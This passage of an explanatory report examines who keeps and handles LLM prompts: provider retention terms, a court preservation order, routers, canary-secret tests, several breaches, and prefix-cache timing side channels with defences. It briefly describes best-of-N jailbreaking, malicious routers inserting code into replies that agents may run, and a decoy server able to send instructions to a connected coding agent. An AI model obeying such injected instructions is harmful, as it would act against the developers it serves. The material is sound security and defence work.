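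Ollama did not respond to a request for comment in January 2026, according to a news story that LexisNexis (2026) reposted. In the same story, a Microsoft security researcher said that the people who create models, the people who deploy them, and security teams share responsibility for safety.

Ollama's developers have a reasonable case for not requiring a login. A new installation is closed to outsiders, and a compulsory login would inconvenience people who use the program only on their own laptop and could break other software that relies on the open API. The case is weaker for Docker, because an owner who copies Ollama's own example ends up with an open port.

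The developers could avoid most of this conflict by requiring a key only when the server listens beyond localhost. Laptop users would notice no difference, and someone who changed the address would have to choose a key or deliberately turn the requirement off. A product like NemoClaw would also have to set a key before making Ollama reachable. Redis, the data store involved in the 2023 ChatGPT leak, introduced a similar protection in 2016 after many owners had left it open to the internet.

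## Who keeps a copy of a prompt, and who handles it on the way?

People who use a hosted service do not have to secure a model server themselves, but they send every prompt to at least one other company, which usually keeps a copy after returning the answer. If the prompt first goes through an app or a model router, the company that runs it may keep a copy too.

### Where the copies end up

The copy that users know about is their conversation history, which they can normally delete. Providers also make copies that users cannot see:

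- Abuse-monitoring logs contain recent prompts and answers, which the provider searches for signs of fraud, hacking and other misuse.
- Engineers save samples of real requests to test new software or find a bug.
- When a user rates an answer, the provider may store the whole conversation with the rating.
- Training data can include conversations from users who have not opted out. Deleting a conversation later does not change a model that has already learned from it.
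- Backups still contain a deleted conversation until the provider overwrites them.
- A court can order a provider to keep data that it would otherwise delete, which lawyers call a legal hold.

Some copies are on the user's own computer. Foma (2026) reports that when a request failed, Hermes, an open-source software agent, saved all of it to a file, including the access key in readable form. When users exported their Hermes profile, the export left out the obvious places for passwords but included these error files. Foma found seven of them on one machine, each with a working key.

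### How long do providers keep prompts?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google treat personal and business accounts differently. The table gives their standard terms at the end of 2025.

| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts | Does it train on them by default? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the company chooses, then up to 30 days | No |
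| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | No |
| Claude, personal | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | The user chooses, with training preselected |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | No |
| Anthropic's API | 30 days | No |
| Gemini app, personal | 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity |
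| Gemini API, paid | 55 days | No |

Providers can keep some prompts much longer than usual. *Security & governance*, a guide for companies that adopt Claude, gives a two-year limit for keeping content that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. When human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Google may also train on prompts from developers who use the Gemini API for free, but not on those from paying developers.

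meshintelligence points out in *Who Reads Your Prompts* that the login a developer uses for Claude Code decides which terms apply. So an employee who signs in with a personal plan may put the company's source code under consumer terms, with training switched on.

Longer storage also makes a break-in worse. At the same level of use, an intruder who copied a five-year log would get roughly 60 times as many prompts as one who copied a 30-day log.

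### What does zero data retention leave out?

Companies with sensitive data often ask for zero data retention. The provider still analyses each prompt and answer before discarding them (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*), so zero retention doesn't protect the data while the request is running.

It also has exceptions. It generally doesn't cover features that have to store something, such as uploaded files, saved conversations and batch jobs that finish hours later. Providers may also keep images they suspect show child sexual abuse, and anything the law requires them to keep.

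Anthropic added a large exception to zero data retention on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days of storage for the company's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, on every platform that offers them. Organisations with zero data retention could keep it for older models but had to give it up to use the covered ones.

The company's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking at many requests together. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each may look like an isolated oddity, but together they are easy to recognise. A spying campaign may also be spread over several accounts and weeks.

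By default, no one at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it. They cannot alter the log that records their access. After 30 days, Anthropic deletes the data unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Many customers in regulated industries still found the rule hard to accept. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how it works:

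1. The customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's access keys.
3. If they find something, they send a warning to the customer.
4. The customer's staff read the conversation and decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to see it.

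Customers can choose their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Anthropic planned to make EFS broadly available in autumn 2026 and gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until then.

With EFS, the customer still keeps a copy of the prompt. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that customers have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. This may suit a bank, which already stores confidential records in the same cloud account and does not have to approve another company to hold its data. But anyone who breaks into that account will find prompts that would no longer exist under zero data retention.

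Sending the warning to the customer is well suited to catching a thief who uses the customer's stolen key, since the customer wants to know about it. It should work less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the warning then goes to the people responsible.

OpenAI had announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier. The system is meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026).

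### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can also order a provider to keep data that it promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copies of its articles. On 13 May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted.

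The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. API customers with zero data retention were not affected either, because OpenAI had none of their text to preserve.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments to users uninvolved in the case, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end it, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, so a chat that a user deleted in July 2025 might still have existed after the order ended.

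The newspapers also obtained some of the chats. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses reduces the risk to users, but people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

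### From the router to the host

A zero data retention agreement binds only the company that agreed to it, and a prompt may pass through several others. Encryption protects each connection separately. A router such as OpenRouter decrypts the request, picks a host, then re-encrypts the request and sends it on.

The router, the host and the developer's server therefore receive the prompt as plain text. A host can limit its access by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area whose memory it is not supposed to be able to read.

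Each company on the route has its own retention terms. Suppose an app keeps its logs for 90 days, the router keeps nothing and the host keeps prompts for 30 days. A readable copy then exists for 90 days, but a user who checked only the host's policy would expect 30.

It can be hard to tell which company holds the data. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the prompts that the 30-day rule covers stay with AWS. If the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, which is a different product, Anthropic handles those prompts itself.

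A router's privacy settings mainly control where it may send a request. On OpenRouter, a customer can exclude hosts that collect data, or allow only endpoints (particular models at particular hosts) that offer zero data retention. OpenRouter can enforce this by skipping every other endpoint. But it cannot check what a host writes to disk, so it must rely on the host's stated policy.

Routers may also be malicious. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid routers, bought through online shops such as Taobao, and 400 free ones for *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026). One paid router and eight free ones added malicious code to the model's replies. Seventeen routers used AWS keys that the researchers had planted in their requests, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key had passed through it.

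Altered replies are especially dangerous for agents, which may run the code they receive without asking anyone. The nine routers that altered replies were 2.1% of the sample, but the sample came from the cheap end of the market. The result is a good reason to avoid unknown free routers, but it is weak evidence about established ones.

Developers also may not know whose server they are using. Security Arsenal describes a decoy model server that scanners found on the internet. Someone relabelled it with the names of popular models and added it to directories of free AI services, and a real coding agent soon connected to it. The agent sent its conversation history, lists of the developer's files and a full list of the actions it could take on the developer's computer. The decoy's operator did not use this access, but could have sent instructions for the agent to carry out.

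### Two million prompts with fake secrets

In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) of Dragos, a security company that specialises in industrial systems, tested widely used services with about two million prompts. Each prompt contained canaries, which were fake secrets such as a web link, a password or an AWS key to an empty account. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, each secret went into only one prompt, sent to one provider. If someone used the secret, Dragos knew which prompt had leaked.

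KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) reports that a test run from July to November 2026 found attackers stealing prompts from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, along with every request Dragos sent to that host in those periods.

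Some of those keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived, which is plausible, though the host has not confirmed it. If so, zero data retention could not have helped, because the attacker had the prompts before the host decided whether to store them. Some of the stolen prompts at the other two hosts carried a zero-data-retention flag.

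The attackers looked for ways to make money from the keys. They tested some within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and tried to switch on AI models at the owners' expense. Secrets from two of the hosts turned up on one rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

Dragos also found people who recorded prompts without needing to break in, by offering models at the lowest price on an open marketplace for AI access. One person in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login by hand. The operator of a router had been forwarding some customers' traffic to this marketplace without telling them, and told Dragos that this had stopped.

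Dragos tried to map the routes by putting an image link in each request and recording which systems fetched it. It traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify. So even a customer who carefully chooses a router and a host may not know everyone who handles a prompt.

The results for one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, cast the most doubt on privacy settings. The lab's systems opened the secret links from more than half the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so those settings did not seem to reduce collection. Prompts sent to American hosts that resold the lab's models triggered the same program.

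A program may open a link automatically, so an opened link alone does not prove that anyone stored the prompt. In one much clearer case, someone posted a prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy.

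*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hosting company Novita has since confirmed a similar undisclosed step, forwarding some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own API.

The test can detect thieves and readers only if they use what they find. It misses anyone who reads a prompt without acting on it or who recognises the canary, so three breached hosts is a minimum for the services tested. Dragos, like Wiz, sells security products, but part of its account has independent support. On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three hosts, withdrew 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention list and notified customers who might have been affected. OpenRouter said the tests had not shown any breach of its own systems.

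### How stored prompts leaked

Together AI, which hosts open models, leaked some of the planted secrets through a store of test data. It told customers in *Security event* (2026) that the incident affected some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. According to Faisal, the company had saved samples of requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mostly on four days, in a private store on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent working on the company's public software then published a key to that store by mistake.

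Together AI's scanning software found the key and the company removed it from the public code, but an outsider had already used it to download the samples. The outsider searched the samples for passwords and keys and tried the ones they found, including five Dragos canaries.

This was probably one of the three breaches that Dragos reported, since the earliest of them dated from mid-July, but Dragos has not named the hosts. Together AI believes that the outsider has deleted the data, but this is hard to verify. Together AI has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and begun checking all proposed code changes for keys. It was still examining the samples for personal data when it disclosed the incident on 21 November.

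The coding company Cursor also lost data that it had stored with a partner. According to Foma's summary of Cursor's update of 13 November 2026, Cursor had given the host Fireworks a key to a storage bucket that the two companies shared, and the key leaked on Fireworks' side. The bucket held records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, that Cursor was allowed to train on because the users had not turned on Privacy Mode.

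Fewer than 0.01% of customers had passwords or keys in these records, but the attacker used them to reach Cursor's internal systems. The attacker then replaced Anthropic's Claude Code extension, a popular add-on in Cursor's marketplace, with a malicious copy. The copy was available for about eleven hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

In January 2025, Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could read and control without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including secret access keys and users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz reported it. Finding the database had taken Wiz only minutes, but Wiz could not establish whether others had found it first.

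302.ai, a company that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude and other models, left a storage bucket on Microsoft's cloud open to the public. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files in the bucket. Images, video and audio took up nearly all the space. The other files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with dates of birth, contact details and home addresses. Several logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai.

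302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted the company. Cybernews found no evidence that criminals had downloaded the data, but did not establish how long the bucket had been open. The model developers were not at fault, and their retention limits had no effect on 302.ai's copies.

An even larger exposure affected Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to several companies' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The app stored its data in Google's Firebase, and an incorrect setting let almost anyone gain access as a logged-in user.

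Intermediaries hold access keys as well as prompts. An attacker broke into Braintrust, which helps companies test their AI applications, and may have obtained its customers' keys for AI providers. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that the affected customers probably included Box, Dropbox and Stripe. A thief with such a key can send requests at the customer's expense and may be able to read files the customer has stored with the provider.

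### Should providers keep prompts at all?

Providers have good reasons to keep some prompts for a short time. Without stored prompts, it is much harder to recognise an attack spread across hundreds of small requests. Engineers may also need the text to diagnose a fault, or to find out whose words leaked in a case like GLM-5.3.

It is harder to judge how much text providers need to keep and for how long. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, some of it involving stolen customer credentials, but does not say in its announcement how many attacks it caught only because it had stored the prompts. Providers could detect many unusual bursts of requests from a record of times, accounts and token counts, without keeping any text. But they could not tell from that record whether someone was asking about software bugs to fix them or to attack a hospital.

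The case for keeping prompts for years is weaker. In November 2026, Cursor still had coding sessions from 2025 because they were useful for training, not because it needed them to detect abuse. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the attacker would have found far fewer passwords, but Cursor would have lost material for improving its models. Users who left training switched on may not have realised that they were also accepting the risk of an attacker finding passwords in their old sessions.

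Companies that need long-lived samples can remove secrets before saving them. Cursor responded to its breach by scanning its stores for passwords and keys, which finds them only after they are on disk. Foma reports that Hermes now hides the access key before it writes an error file. Removing secrets this way works well for keys, which have a recognisable format, but software is much less likely to detect that a paragraph about a merger or a patient's illness is confidential.

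## What does separating customers cost, and which defences are worth it?

Deleting stored prompts sooner takes almost no computing power. Separating customers while their requests are running is more expensive, because sharing machines and caches makes the service cheap.

### The price of a separate prefix cache

Suppose *N* tenants begin their prompts with the same *S* tokens of instructions. If they share a prefix cache, the server processes those tokens once. If each tenant has a separate cache, it processes them *N* times:

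extra prefill = (*N* − 1) × *S* tokens

If 100 tenants use the same 2,119-token prompt opening but have separate caches, the server processes 211,900 tokens instead of 2,119. In Addagada's test on an A100, a cache hit on an opening of that length saved 116.8 milliseconds. If 99 tenants each lose that saving once, that adds 11.6 seconds of GPU time, which costs less than a cent at an assumed price of $2 an hour.

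The server has to do this work again whenever the cached copies expire. If each tenant sends *R* requests before that happens, the average time to first token in milliseconds is

shared cache: 32.8 + 116.8 / (*N* × *R*)

separate caches: 32.8 + 116.8 / *R*

| Requests per tenant before the copy expires | Shared cache | Separate caches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0 ms | 149.6 ms |
| 10 | 32.9 ms | 44.5 ms |
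| 100 | 32.8 ms | 34.0 ms |

Busy customers would barely notice separate caches, but customers who send few requests would lose cache hits. If the service deletes entries after five minutes without use, a customer who sends one request every ten minutes never gets a hit. In a shared cache, other customers' requests with the same instructions would keep those instructions available.

Separate copies also take up memory. For Llama-3-70B, the KV cache for 2,119 tokens takes about 0.69 gigabytes, so 100 copies need 69 gigabytes, most of an H100's memory. The server would have to delete entries sooner or move them to slower storage.

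Giving tenants separate caches sacrifices little reuse when their prompts have little in common. If two 5,000-token prompts share only their first 50 tokens, a shared cache saves at most 1% of prefill. Alibaba's records are close to this case, since nearly all reuse came from a user's own earlier requests.

Other collections of prompts overlap more. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, measured possible reuse in three of them. In one set of ChatGPT conversations, it was 25% between users and 7% within a user's own prompts. The corresponding figures were 9% and 31% for a set of multi-turn chats, and 63% and zero for a third set. These were not records of live traffic, so they don't show how often an entry would still have been in the cache when someone needed it.

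Measured slowdowns vary just as widely. In Chu and colleagues' first tests, giving each user a separate cache lengthened the time to first token by 2% to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter one. In a later test with conversations, the increase was 118% on DeepSeek-R1. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found an increase of about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model, their server handled at most about 14 requests per second with separate caches and about 1.6 times as many with a shared cache. Both teams were proposing alternatives to full separation and chose workloads in which users' prompts overlap, so a typical service may slow down less.

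### A salt for each customer

The simplest way to separate customers is an optional cache salt. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the server mixes the salt into the hash of the first block, so two customers with different salts can't share any blocks.

SGLang's defaults are similar. Prefix caching is on, according to *Server arguments*, and *SGLang RadixCache & Memory Management* shows that the engine separates entries only when a request carries an extra key, such as a salt. The documentation gives a default page size of one token, the easiest setting to attack. But the default scheduling rule is first come, first served, so the published PromptPeek attack works only if the operator has chosen the rule that favours requests with long cached openings.

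Hosted services differ in how widely they share cached text by default. According to W&B's *Prefix caching*, requests to its inference service that set no salt may reuse cached text across callers. T-Systems' *Prefix caching* describes a stricter default, in which only requests with the same API key share cache entries. The service extends sharing to the whole organisation, or to all tenants who use the model, only if the customer asks for it.

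A salt protects customers only if an attacker cannot use the same one. If a gateway accepts any salt a customer sends, and a company uses its own name, a stranger can type that name too. T-Systems avoids this by applying custom salts only within a customer's own project. Addagada proposes that the server calculate the salt from a secret key and the customer's verified identity:

salt = HMAC(secret key, customer identity)

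HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can predict without the key. Calculating it took 1.3 microseconds, so the only significant drawback is that customers no longer share cache entries. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the simulation, because an attacker can hit another customer's entry only if two hashes collide.

This works only if the server can identify each customer. If a model router sends thousands of people's requests through one account, they all get the same salt. Requests also end up in a common cache if a gateway fails to add the salt to them.

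Addagada also suggests adding the salt later in the prompt, at the first block that might contain private text. Customers could then share a public preamble and nothing after it. With 2,000 public tokens and 119 private ones, the first token would take an estimated 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the time that full sharing saves. With 1,500 public tokens, it would keep 63%. No one has measured this on a real server, and vLLM's salt can only go at the start. The method leaves the preamble open to guessing, so it is unsuitable for a company whose standing instructions are secret.

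### Sharing only text that looks harmless

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, decides automatically what customers may share. It keeps every new cache block private at first, then checks the text in the background and shares the block if it finds nothing sensitive:

1. Fixed rules look for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers.
2. A model with one billion parameters looks for less obvious personal details.
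3. If the small model is unsure, the service's main model reads the text along with the recent conversation. Fewer than 8% of requests get this far.

Customers don't have to wait for the checks. Throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times as high as with separate caches, and the slowdown for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 118% to 34%.

SafeKV's main weakness is that its checks can miss secrets. The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary examples but only about 50% accurate when the text was sensitive because of something said earlier. The main model did much better on such cases, but it checks only those where the small model has low confidence. If the small model labels a secret as safe with high confidence, SafeKV shares it.

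As a second safeguard, SafeKV divides the number of users who hit a block by the number of hits. If 40 people hit a block 50 times in total, the ratio is 0.8. If an attacker with two accounts hits it 50 times in total, the ratio is 0.04, and SafeKV makes the block private again. This works against repeated probing but not against someone who tests a single guess once. Overall, attackers could not tell hits from misses in over 94% of the periods measured.

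*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SafeKV rebuilt from its description, because the code was not public. This version missed secrets in about 3% of prompts, including "I pick up insulin weekly" and "I work in the only bakery in the city". Its second check took about two seconds, compared with about 0.12 seconds in Chu and colleagues' tests, partly because the check shared a GPU with the main model. Pennas and colleagues were comparing SafeKV with their own system, so SafeKV may perform better than these results suggest.

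### Stopping the second guess

CacheSolidarity ignores what the text means and records who created each block. Suppose a support chatbot puts the same long instructions before every customer's name:

1. User A's prompt contains the instructions and "John Doe". All the new blocks belong to A.
2. User B's prompt contains the same instructions and another name. B reuses the instructions, and the system flags the last block that A and B have in common.
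3. User C, an attacker, sends the instructions and "John Doe". C can reuse the instructions but nothing beyond the flag, so the server processes the name again.

C's correct guess therefore takes as long as a wrong one. In tests, CacheSolidarity performed within 5% to 10% of full sharing, and its checks added 0.007 milliseconds per request.

Pennas and colleagues prove that an attacker learns nothing about other users' cached text, with two exceptions. The system cannot protect a secret in the first block, because there is no earlier block to flag. It also cannot stop a correct first guess if no one else has shared the prompt's opening before. In their data, at most 1.35% of prompts had a secret in the first block, and a language model guessed the secret on its first try in 3.2% of prompts on average.

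That average is little help in assessing an attacker who only wants to confirm that someone has uploaded a particular document, because that takes only one guess.

CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when the server is so busy that cache hits and misses take about the same time. This saves work but is safe only if the attacker relies on measuring the time to first token. Sun and Xiao's method of counting steps in the queue still worked on a moderately busy server, so operators with sensitive data should leave the protection on.

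### Disguising a cache hit

A provider could also share the whole cache among customers and delay the replies that come from it. But caching can shorten the time to first token by up to 73%, according to work cited by Chu and colleagues, and delaying every cache hit would remove most of that benefit.

Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, delays replies only when someone appears to be guessing. For each customer, it counts how many different continuations they have tried after a sensitive opening. By default, the first gets a normal reply. If a second follows quickly, Mirage holds back the reply until about 97% of genuine cache misses would have started:

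delay = max(0, target time − actual time)

The defence delays the rest of the answer by the same amount, so the text does not arrive in a telltale burst. Meanwhile, the GPU works on other requests. After two quick guesses, the customer has to wait about 138 seconds before replies return to normal speed.

In one test, a normal first request took 150 milliseconds, and the same request took 418 milliseconds during an attack. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues' attack succeeded 92.4% of the time without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. A small leak remained, which Yan and Zhang estimate at no more than 0.06 bits per delayed guess. An eight-digit account number contains about 27 bits, so recovering one at that rate would take at least 440 guesses. The 0.06-bit estimate comes from one classifier, and a better one might extract more information from each guess.

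Mirage has the same problem with first guesses as CacheSolidarity. It also keeps a separate count for each logged-in customer, so an attacker with 100 accounts gets 100 guesses at normal speed. An operator can delay the first guess too, but then every request with a sensitive opening takes about 417 milliseconds.

Delays also don't help if the provider reports the number of cached tokens or charges less for them. Sun and Xiao's queue attack would probably still work despite the delays.

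### Should customers be separate by default?

Sharing a cache is most attractive when a very large model has long, common instructions and many customers who each send few requests. Separate caches could then double the time to first token, and every customer would wait longer for protection against an attack that few people are likely to attempt. Yan and Zhang object that separate caches give up the reuse that prefix caching was meant to provide.

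The sharing systems all leave an attacker some way to confirm a single guess, which may be enough. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge that full separation is the only reliable choice for anyone who needs complete protection. OpenAI and Anthropic already separate organisations or workspaces, so separation is evidently practical for large providers.

Separation is the better default because customers usually cannot judge this risk. Providers can still recover much of the lost speed by sharing text that its owner has declared public, such as the published instructions of a popular coding agent. Chu and colleagues tested this rule with a common system prompt of about 8,192 tokens and found it slightly faster than SafeKV. Providers need no software to guess what is sensitive, and a cache hit reveals only that someone used a public prompt.

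### Renting the whole machine

A customer who rents dedicated GPUs doesn't share a cache or batch with other customers. If the GLM-5.3 bug had occurred on such a machine, the leftover memory pages would have contained only the customer's own earlier requests. MIG partitions separate customers more cheaply for small models, but those customers still share some hardware.

The cost per token of a dedicated machine depends on how busy the customer keeps it. At the speeds Cloudflare measured for Kimi K2.6, a customer who rented the system and sent one request at a time would pay about 17.5 times as much per token as one who kept 64 requests running. A company that filled the system for eight hours a day and left it idle the rest of the time would pay three times as much per token as one that filled it around the clock.

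Customers with dedicated GPUs may still share a gateway and logging system with other customers. Dedicated GPUs would not have prevented ChatGPT's 2023 leak, which happened in the software that fetched users' data. A customer's staff also share a cache with each other unless the operator adds salts.

### What does a trusted execution environment prove?

Dedicated machines keep other customers out, but the host can still read the prompts. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is meant to prevent that. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, and recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the protection to the model's calculations.

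Customers can check an enclave from a distance through a process called attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software in it.
2. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published code.
4. If they match, it encrypts the prompt so that only this enclave can read it.

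This shows that a genuine chip started the expected software, but not that the software is free of bugs or keeps customers apart. An enclave running the faulty version of SGLang could have leaked the same memory pages as Cloudflare's servers did. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells private inference, warns that ordinary cache salts depend on a trustworthy operator. An operator that chooses the salts could give an attacker the victim's salt.

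In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential mode slowed most typical requests by less than 7%, with almost no slowdown for large models and long prompts. Most of the delay came from encrypting data as it moved between the CPU and the GPU. A service that sends gigabytes of KV cache from prefill to decode machines has more data to encrypt, so it could slow down more. Nvidia promises almost no loss of speed on its newer Blackwell GPUs.

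Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's memory encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text each time. The researchers used these repeated patterns to recover secret keys, including those that sign attestations. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine pass the customer's check. The researchers also showed that this could undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs.

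This attack requires access to the data centre and control of the machine's software, so another customer can't carry it out over the internet. An enclave is supposed to keep out people with that access and control, but Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their products' protection.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

In November 2026, an attacker remotely took control of a server run by NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) explains that the attacker used a flaw in SGLang to run code on the server. On 8 November, the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. Memory encryption did not prevent this because the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment, where prompts have to be readable.

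Attestation might not have revealed the intrusion either. It normally records the software the enclave started with, and an attacker who breaks in later may leave that record unchanged.

The attacker also went beyond the inference server and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents that ran on an older system outside the enclave. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker had taken stored conversations or uploaded files from its Private Chat service. It fixed the flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and reported the problem to SGLang.

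Confidential inference makes it harder for a host to read prompts, but customers still depend on the inference engine. Its public code lets them check which version is running, though they, or someone they trust, still have to find the bugs in it.

### Leaving nothing to steal

Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each user's data after answering the request, which limits what an intruder could find. Apple introduced it in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The servers keep no prompts for debugging and have no remote login through which Apple's staff could look at a running request. Apple publishes the servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and a user's device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run a published version.

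An intruder who broke into a server that keeps no archive of past requests could still read new ones as they arrived, but not older ones. This would have greatly reduced the exposure in cases like Cursor's, where the attacker found coding sessions from the previous year.

The design also prevents Apple from searching old prompts for attacks spread over several weeks, or looking up the text that caused a fault. Deleting everything after each answer also rules out keeping a user's KV cache for the next request. That matters little for a short request to rewrite an email, but coding agents get about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache, according to *TraceLab*. Without it, the server would have to process about 25 times as many prompt tokens.
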